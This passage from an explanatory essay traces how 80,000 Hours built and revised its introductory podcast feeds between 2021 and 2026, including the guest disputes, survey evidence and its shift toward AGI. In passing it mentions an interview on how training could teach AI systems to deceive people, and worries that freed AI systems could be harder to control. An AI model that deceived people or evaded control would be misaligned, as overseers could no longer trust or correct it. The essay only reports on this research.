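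The other substitution was clearly a response to the forum discussion. On 21 April Wiblin and Harris said they would record a new interview with someone who favoured work with stronger evidence or quicker benefits, and asked for suggestions. Peter Hurford of Rethink Priorities volunteered and listed other candidates, including Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, whom Wiblin and Harris eventually chose.

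On 27 April, 80,000 Hours announced that Cotra's interview would replace Christiano's and that the near-termist interview would probably replace Denkenberger's. The series would then contain very little about individual causes, most of it in Karnofsky's interview. Plant thought the new structure seemed "pretty good", though he wished 80,000 Hours had consulted him beforehand. Bensinger thought it would be sad if the aim was to send a signal or keep a coalition together rather than to improve what listeners learned. Plant replied on 4 May that there was nothing wrong with caring about coalitions. He argued that altruists who disagree all gain by directing newcomers to one another, and he feared that they would otherwise start competing.

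80,000 Hours' revised list runs as follows, and lasts just over 24 hours:

1. Holden Karnofsky
2. Toby Ord
3. Alexander Berger
4. Spencer Greenberg
5. Will MacAskill
6. Ajeya Cotra
7. Philip Tetlock
8. Hilary Greaves
9. Benjamin Todd
10. Benjamin Todd, with Arden Koehler

Listeners now hear Berger's case for near-term work directly after Ord's case for the long-term future. The listing still dates every episode to 12 April 2021, three months before Berger's interview first aired, so he appears to have been included from the start.

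The new list covers more views but draws on fewer institutions. Three of the ten interviews are with Karnofsky, Berger and Cotra, who all worked for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. Including Hurford would have added a different organisation.

### Cotra on dividing the money

Cotra's job was to help Open Philanthropy decide how to divide its spending among moral outlooks. Karnofsky had introduced this approach, called worldview diversification, in the first interview. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Cotra describes three outlooks: longtermism, near-termism centred on humans, and near-termism that includes animals.

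The foundation could give each outlook a share that matches how likely it is to be right. Or it could multiply that likelihood by the amount of good at stake and give everything to the winner. Cotra says that a longtermist may think the future matters ten to thirty orders of magnitude more than the present. Take the lowest figure, and suppose longtermism has only a 1% chance of being right:

0.01 × 10¹⁰ = 10⁸

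The longtermist stakes are still about a hundred million times as large, so the whole budget goes to longtermism. This is much like the fanaticism that troubles MacAskill in the fifth interview.

Cotra's third method is to imagine the outlooks as partners who made a deal before they knew what the world was like. If asteroids turned out to be the only threat to humanity, with a one-in-ten-million chance of causing extinction, the longtermist partner would give up much of its share, as it had agreed to do in return for more money in a dangerous world. The method is hard to apply because nobody knows what the partners should have expected at the start, such as how many suffering animals there would be or how many stars to settle. Cotra would divide perhaps a quarter of the money this way.

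Cotra thinks the two camps differ more in temperament than in doctrine. Near-termists care about future people, and would be glad to wipe out malaria partly for their sake. But they distrust long chains of philosophical argument, which Cotra compares to a train to "crazy town". Longtermists stay on the train after near-termists have got off. Cotra was once more willing to ride to the end, until she studied the later stops. One is the doomsday argument, which holds that people should be surprised to find themselves so early in a very long history, and so should suspect that humanity will end soon. Another is the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. These ideas were stranger than she was comfortable with, and they gave her more sympathy for people who had got off one stop earlier.

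Ord's case depends on later centuries being much safer than this one. Cotra connects that safety with settling space, which could make humanity far larger and far harder to destroy. She thinks a long future on Earth alone isn't enough to make existential risk the top priority.

Karnofsky's rough guess about when transformative AI would arrive had helped make AI a focus of Open Philanthropy. In 2018 and early 2019, the foundation was planning to spend much more and its staff wanted a better-supported estimate, so Cotra began to study the question in detail. According to the abstract of Wiblin and Harris' interview, she concluded that transformative AI was perhaps 30 to 40 years away, which would be between 2051 and 2061.

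Cotra's episode in the introduction feed dates from January 2021, and she has since come to expect greater change, sooner. In a later interview with Wiblin, she said there was a "pretty good chance" that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the age of hunter-gatherers. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, which rebroadcast the conversation, she now assesses risks at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

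### Berger on near-term work

Berger was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and ran its programmes on global health, farm animals and scientific research. In *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* (2021), he bases his case on donors' ability to save many lives cheaply, see whether their efforts are working, and correct mistakes. He says that funding for campaigns against battery cages grew more than tenfold because donors could see the early victories. Trials can show whether a new insecticide makes bed nets more effective. He says he would have questioned his foundation's grants for criminal justice reform if American prisons had filled up after five years of funding.

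Berger accepts that most of what matters morally may lie in the far future, but he doubts that people can predict their effects on it well enough to be guided by them. He prefers what Karnofsky calls cluster thinking, relying on several moderately good arguments and never giving one argument enormous weight, however powerful it would be if right. He also says Open Philanthropy's longtermist team was spending well below its budget because it didn't know where to put the money.

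Some longtermist work might even do harm. If one in every thousand people who think about the vast future decides they would rather prevent it, and destroying humanity is a thousand times easier than protecting it, then drawing attention to existential risk could be dangerous. Berger is also unconvinced by vaguer projects, such as improving society's judgement. He says nobody has shown that leaders who predict events better are less likely to start wars. If the aim is to improve the world generally, he would rather make people healthier and richer, because there are known ways to do that.

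He acknowledges that Open Philanthropy had spent years looking for something clearly better than GiveWell's recommended charities and had only found causes that were about as good. He thinks longtermism has too few supporters and doesn't want to talk anyone out of it. The critics got a guest who explains why a thoughtful person might choose near-term work, but he doesn't make the argument Bensinger had asked for, that longtermism is false. *Village gossip, pesticide bans, and gene drives* (80,000 Hours, 2026), a compilation on global health, still opens with his case.

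Berger also complains to Wiblin that longtermists make their views sound more ordinary than they are, by talking about peace or pandemic preparedness when most of the work he sees is on AI, extreme biological risks and recruiting more effective altruists. He says even the work on pandemics concentrates on outbreaks ten or a hundred times worse than COVID-19. Wiblin agrees that AI is probably the main concern. But he says 80,000 Hours talks to many people who want to work on war, government or international relations, some because AI wouldn't suit them and some because they don't expect it to matter so soon.

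### The companion feed and the missing AI episode

The second collection appeared on 6 October 2021. 80,000 Hours (2021), in *Launching 'Effective Altruism: Ten Global Problems'*, listed these subjects and guests:

- Existential risk: Toby Ord
- Poverty in developing countries: Rachel Glennerster
- Pandemics and nuclear war: Andy Weber
- AI: Brian Christian
- Factory farming: Lewis Bollard
- Criminal justice reform: Jennifer Doleac
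- Journalism: Ezra Klein
- Climate change: Mark Lynas
- Food supplies after a catastrophe: David Denkenberger
- The suffering of wild animals: Persis Eskander

In the same post, Keiran and Rob confirmed that they had added Berger and Cotra to the introduction feed. They said they had always planned a fairly abstract feed about how 80,000 Hours thinks and a more concrete one about what the movement does, and that they would promote the two similarly. The first person to reply asked why criminal justice reform counted as a global problem.

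The critics now had the interviews with Bollard and Glennerster that Tan had asked for in April, but in the companion feed rather than the introduction feed. Christiano's removal also left the introduction feed without an episode devoted to AI. The companion feed had one with the writer Brian Christian, in which 80,000 Hours promised listeners an account of how advances in AI "could go very right or very wrong". People who play only the introduction feed still hear Karnofsky's reasons for worrying about AI, Ord's ranking of it as the greatest threat, and Cotra's forecast, but no longer hear an AI researcher explain how developers might keep such systems under control.

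## Use as a first step into the movement, and the later turn to AI

The introduction feed opens by explaining effective altruism and ends with careers advice. A newcomer could find it by searching for "effective altruism" in a podcast app, following a link from a friend, or hearing about it at a local discussion group. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which looks after the movement's community, also promotes it on EffectiveAltruism.org. The site's *Resources* page lists the feed first among eight podcasts, which include shows by two of the feed's guests, Karnofsky and Greenberg.

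The careers advice comes in the closing recording, "What's next". 80,000 Hours tells listeners who liked the ideas that they can apply for a free call with its one-on-one team. The advisers discuss career options, introduce callers to people in their chosen field and help them work out what to do next.

### A day of listening

On the feed's page, 80,000 Hours promises to get people "quickly" up to speed. These are the running times of the revised list:

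| Recording | Hours, minutes and seconds |
|---|---|
| Episode zero | 0:09:35 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2:36:04 |
| Toby Ord | 2:10:32 |
| Alexander Berger | 2:53:44 |
| Spencer Greenberg | 2:17:12 |
| Will MacAskill | 1:52:46 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2:56:27 |
| Philip Tetlock | 2:17:25 |
| Hilary Greaves | 2:48:33 |
| Benjamin Todd | 2:57:13 |
| Benjamin Todd and Arden Koehler | 1:22:37 |
| What's next | 0:02:52 |
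| **Total** | **24:25:00** |

The economics blog Marginal Revolution recommended every episode but teased Wiblin for having "a funny idea" of what "quickly" means. Someone who listened for half an hour a day would need seven weeks to finish the series. The feed is short only in comparison with the main show, whose more than 200 interviews would take nearly 500 hours at the same average length.

The series' length also affects who hears about the careers call. 80,000 Hours offers it after the tenth interview, so people who listen in order will have spent a full day on these ideas by then. That may suit a charity with a limited number of advisers, but a listener who stops after the Ord interview won't reach the offer.

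### Evidence that it brings people in

The best available figures cover 80,000 Hours as a whole rather than this series. The EA Survey asks people in the movement where they first heard of it. In the 2020 survey, Rethink Priorities received 1,912 answers to this question. Of these, 16% named a personal contact, 13% named 80,000 Hours, and 9% named a book, article or blog post. The same three answers led in *EA Survey 2022*, with 22.6%, 13.5% and 13.1% respectively. 80,000 Hours was the only organisation among the three. Plant had cited a figure of 17% for 80,000 Hours during the 2021 dispute.

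80,000 Hours looks more influential when people are asked what helped them get involved in effective altruism, rather than where they first heard of it. In 2022, 58.0% chose 80,000 Hours and 44.0% chose personal contact (respondents could give more than one answer). The charity also seems to have reached people the movement otherwise missed. In the 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities found that non-white respondents were significantly more likely to have first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours, and that the charity seemed to recruit more women.

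These figures combine the website, the careers advice and the podcasts. The main 80,000 Hours show averages 4.7 stars from 310 ratings on Apple Podcasts, which measures only how much those listeners like it. There seem to be no published figures on how many people start the introduction feed, finish it, or then apply for a call.

The survey couldn't easily detect the feed's effect. People who search for "effective altruism" in a podcast app have already heard of it elsewhere, and those who get the feed from a friend will probably answer "personal contact", even if it was mostly the interviews that persuaded them. The survey also reaches only people who joined the movement, so it misses the newcomers Tan and Nanda worried about, who listen for a while and decide the movement isn't for them.

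The feed began between the 2020 and 2022 surveys, and the share who first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours rose by half a percentage point. The share might have fallen without the feed, so this small rise doesn't show that the feed failed. Measuring its effect would require comparing similar newcomers who received different introductions, for instance by giving some university groups the feed and others a short book.

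The praise on the feed's page is even weaker evidence, because 80,000 Hours chose the quotations and several come from people who already listened regularly. One calls the Greaves interview "probably my favourite episode yet". Another, who is "pretty sympathetic to longtermism", was glad to hear Berger defend the alternative. That is a good result for an interview about disagreement, but the 2021 critics had wanted Berger's episode mainly for people who weren't sympathetic to longtermism.

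### The AI feed of 2023

When 80,000 Hours dropped Christiano's interview from the introduction feed, the feed no longer had an AI researcher. The interview's original show notes had described it as the top resource for people who wanted to help shape the development of AI. In September 2023, 80,000 Hours reused it as the third episode of "The 80,000 Hours Podcast on Artificial Intelligence". 80,000 Hours (2023) described the outlook of the ten interviews as longtermist, concerned with existential risk, or "effective altruism flavoured".

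The first episode was the Brian Christian interview from the companion feed. The second was a new interview with Cotra about how training could teach AI systems to deceive people. Christiano's episode was followed by interviews with Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, Chris Olah (on the inner workings of neural networks), Richard Ngo of OpenAI, and Ben Garfinkel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The last three interviews covered explosive economic growth, AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and how to stop thieves from copying valuable models.

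Garfinkel offered newcomers a long examination of whether the case for AI risk was sound, which the introduction feed lacked. He thought that the classic arguments relied on vague ideas such as "optimisation power", and on stories in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else. The arguments also assume that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn, but machines already learn to recognise faces, which nobody can define precisely either. He said that very little had been written about AI accidents on this scale apart from Bostrom's book and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. His complaint applies to Ord's interview, which leaves the reasons for worrying about AI to Bostrom's book.

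Garfinkel still thought AI was among the best things to work on, because few people were doing it and no other way of improving the far future was certain to work. Shah also took a middle position, saying that nobody had a very compelling argument either that AI would be dangerous by default or that it would be safe.

### The change of strategy in 2025

Until 2025 the AI feed was one of several offerings. On 20 March that year, Niel Bowerman, by then chief executive of 80,000 Hours, announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) that the whole organisation would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI). 80,000 Hours mostly used a definition from DeepMind, which describes AGI as a system that does at least as well as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

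Bowerman gave three reasons:

- AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier.
- There was still time to influence it before laws and norms were settled.
- 80,000 Hours was in a position to help more people do so.

The charity had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, but it now changed how it would use its staff. It would publish few if any new articles on subjects other than helping AI go well, do little or no research into other careers, and spend less effort on building the effective altruism community. Existing articles and recordings would stay available, though 80,000 Hours might promote the written material on other subjects less. This was a bigger change for the podcast than for the careers advisers, who were already giving priority to people interested in AI risk.

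80,000 Hours has since moved its forecast back a little. After January 2026, it replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade" in the website version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

The forum discussion resembled the one in 2021, except that people were now arguing about everything 80,000 Hours would make, rather than two or three interviews in a list of ten. Denkenberger, whose interview the charity had dropped from the introduction feed, joked that longtermism was already the "small tent" and AI alone would be the "very small tent".

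The most popular objection came from a commenter called Rockwell, whose reply to Bowerman got 185 points. Rockwell found the new direction exciting but wanted a separate organisation to pursue it. Rockwell argued that 80,000 Hours had built up trust and a high search ranking over thirteen years, and that smaller careers charities couldn't replace it soon. Cody Fenwick replied for 80,000 Hours that a separate website was still possible, but that the existing one didn't convey how urgent the staff thought AI was. Koehler, who by then led the web programme, said the charity existed to point people towards whatever it believed was most pressing.

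The commenter zdgroff worked on AI full-time and mostly accepted longtermism, but still thought a central organisation shouldn't commit entirely to one cause. zdgroff noted that about 30% of people in the movement say they wouldn't have joined if it hadn't focused on the cause they cared about most. Koehler agreed that 80,000 Hours would lose some of its audience, but hoped to attract others, such as older people who respond to urgency. She also thought a smaller audience might still do more good, because some careers achieve so much more than others. Neither had an estimate of how many newcomers the charity would gain or lose.

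Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, said the group ended its introductory course by asking students to sign up for careers advice from 80,000 Hours, much as the feed does. The organisers were already uneasy about presenting this as advice on every kind of career, and expected to stop. Nick Laing said that sending students there would now feel like a bait and switch, since all the advice led to AI. Nanda disagreed. He thought that if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice should lead, it was far better to admit them than to give "the mere appearance of openness".

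Nanda is right about honesty, but honesty doesn't solve Birnbaum's problem, because students who haven't chosen a cause still need somebody to talk to. Commenters suggested Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, a general careers charity.

Laing also couldn't see how the change would help people get into effective altruism. Bowerman replied, "Our purpose is not to get people into EA", and said the aim was to help solve the world's most pressing problems. Laing answered that 80,000 Hours brought in a great many people whatever its purpose, and the surveys support this. Oscar Howie of the Centre for Effective Altruism said the centre would keep promoting the movement's principles rather than any one cause, and help fill some of the gaps.

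David Mathers criticized the forecast Bowerman had cited. It came from the forecasting site Metaculus, and an AI could meet the question's criteria by passing a few tests, without doing any work that lasts days or weeks. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy for AGI and said he had included it mainly to show how much expectations had changed.

Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to the charity's reputation if AI progress stalled. Koehler accepted the risk and said slow progress would be worse for 80,000 Hours but better for the world.

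### The new selection of June 2026

80,000 Hours replaced the contents of the AI feed on 5 June 2026. It now calls the feed "a crash course on transformative AI" and promises to tell listeners how they can influence the technology (80,000 Hours, 2026).

| No. | Guest | Original interview | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will MacAskill | 2025 | A century of change in ten years |
| 2 | Ajeya Cotra | 2023 | How training could teach AI to deceive |
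| 3 | Carl Shulman | 2024 | The economy after AGI |
| 4 | Rose Hadshar | 2026 | AI and the concentration of power |
| 5 | Helen Toner | 2025 | China, the Gulf states and AI |
| 6 | Beth Barnes | 2025 | Measuring what AI can do |
| 7 | Richard Moulange | 2026 | AI and biological weapons |
| 8 | Robert Long | 2026 | Whether AI could be conscious |
| 9 | Neel Nanda | 2025 | Looking inside AI models |
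| 10 | Holden Karnofsky | 2025 | Practical work on AI safety |

The crash course lasts about 33 and a half hours, nine hours longer than the introduction feed. Cotra's interview is the only one that also appeared in 2023. 80,000 Hours has now removed Christiano's interview from two introductory series.

In 2023 most of the guests talked about whether developers could make AI do what they intended. More of the new selection covers what happens if AI works as intended. Hadshar argues that elections and strikes could lose their force once governments no longer need human workers, even without a coup. Long worries both that people might exploit AI systems that can suffer and that they might rush to free systems that can't, making those systems harder to control.

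None of the new guests really takes Garfinkel's place, since they all agree that powerful AI is a serious danger, though they disagree about much else. Nanda says his field, which tries to interpret a model's reasoning from its internal workings, will probably not achieve its most ambitious goals, and he recommends combining several imperfect safeguards. Barnes and Wiblin discuss the case against safety-minded people joining the leading AI companies, and Karnofsky argues for joining them. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, a conflict of interest that 80,000 Hours discloses in the show notes.

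Barnes runs METR, which times skilled people on tasks and then tests AI models on the same tasks. The "7-month rule" in her episode's title is METR's finding that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. In the show notes, 80,000 Hours puts that length at about an hour in 2024.

Three guests, MacAskill, Cotra and Karnofsky, appear in both the introduction feed and the AI feed, and MacAskill has changed the most. In the introduction feed he recommends a "long reflection" of perhaps ten thousand years. In the AI feed he expects AI to compress a century of progress into a decade, probably starting within three to seven years of the 2025 interview. At that speed, he says, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. He now works only on AGI because he thinks decisions made in the next few years could affect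 the next million years.

80,000 Hours doesn't mention effective altruism on the new feed's page, where it promises to explain how AI works, what could go well or badly, and where listeners might fit in. The phrase still appears in the feed's search keywords and in the notes on MacAskill, whom 80,000 Hours calls a "founding figure of effective altruism". A newcomer can therefore hear the whole series and look for a career in AI safety without learning much about the movement that produced the series. By 1 December 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) had added three bonus episodes to the ten interviews and the opening trailer.

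### The main show and the introduction feed now

80,000 Hours used to describe its main show as being about "the world's most pressing problems" and how to use a career to solve them. It now promises "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else". The show still covers other subjects to some extent. On the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours still says under the new slogan that guests weigh up the case for working on "different issues". One of the seven episodes from April and May 2026 was about global health, though it was a compilation of 17 past guests. In another, MacAskill discussed the future of effective altruism in an age of AGI.

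The introduction feed is still available, with the same ten interviews it has had since late 2021. Some of the details are old. Open Philanthropy, where three of the guests worked, has renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and Karnofsky and Cotra have left. 80,000 Hours still suggests playing the introduction and companion feeds early on. For people who want less about longtermism and careers, it recommends:

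- MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*
- the philosopher Peter Singer's course on Coursera
- EffectiveAltruism.org
- Effective Altruism Virtual Programs, which are online courses
- the EA Reading List

The third recommendation partly leads back to the start, because EffectiveAltruism.org puts the introduction feed at the top of its podcast list.

"What's next" still offers listeners the help in their "chosen fields" that it offered in 2021, but 80,000 Hours now researches almost nothing outside AI. A listener whom Berger persuades to work on global health may be better off with Probably Good, and one who wants to work on factory farming could try Animal Advocacy Careers. 80,000 Hours named both organisations when it announced its shift to AI.
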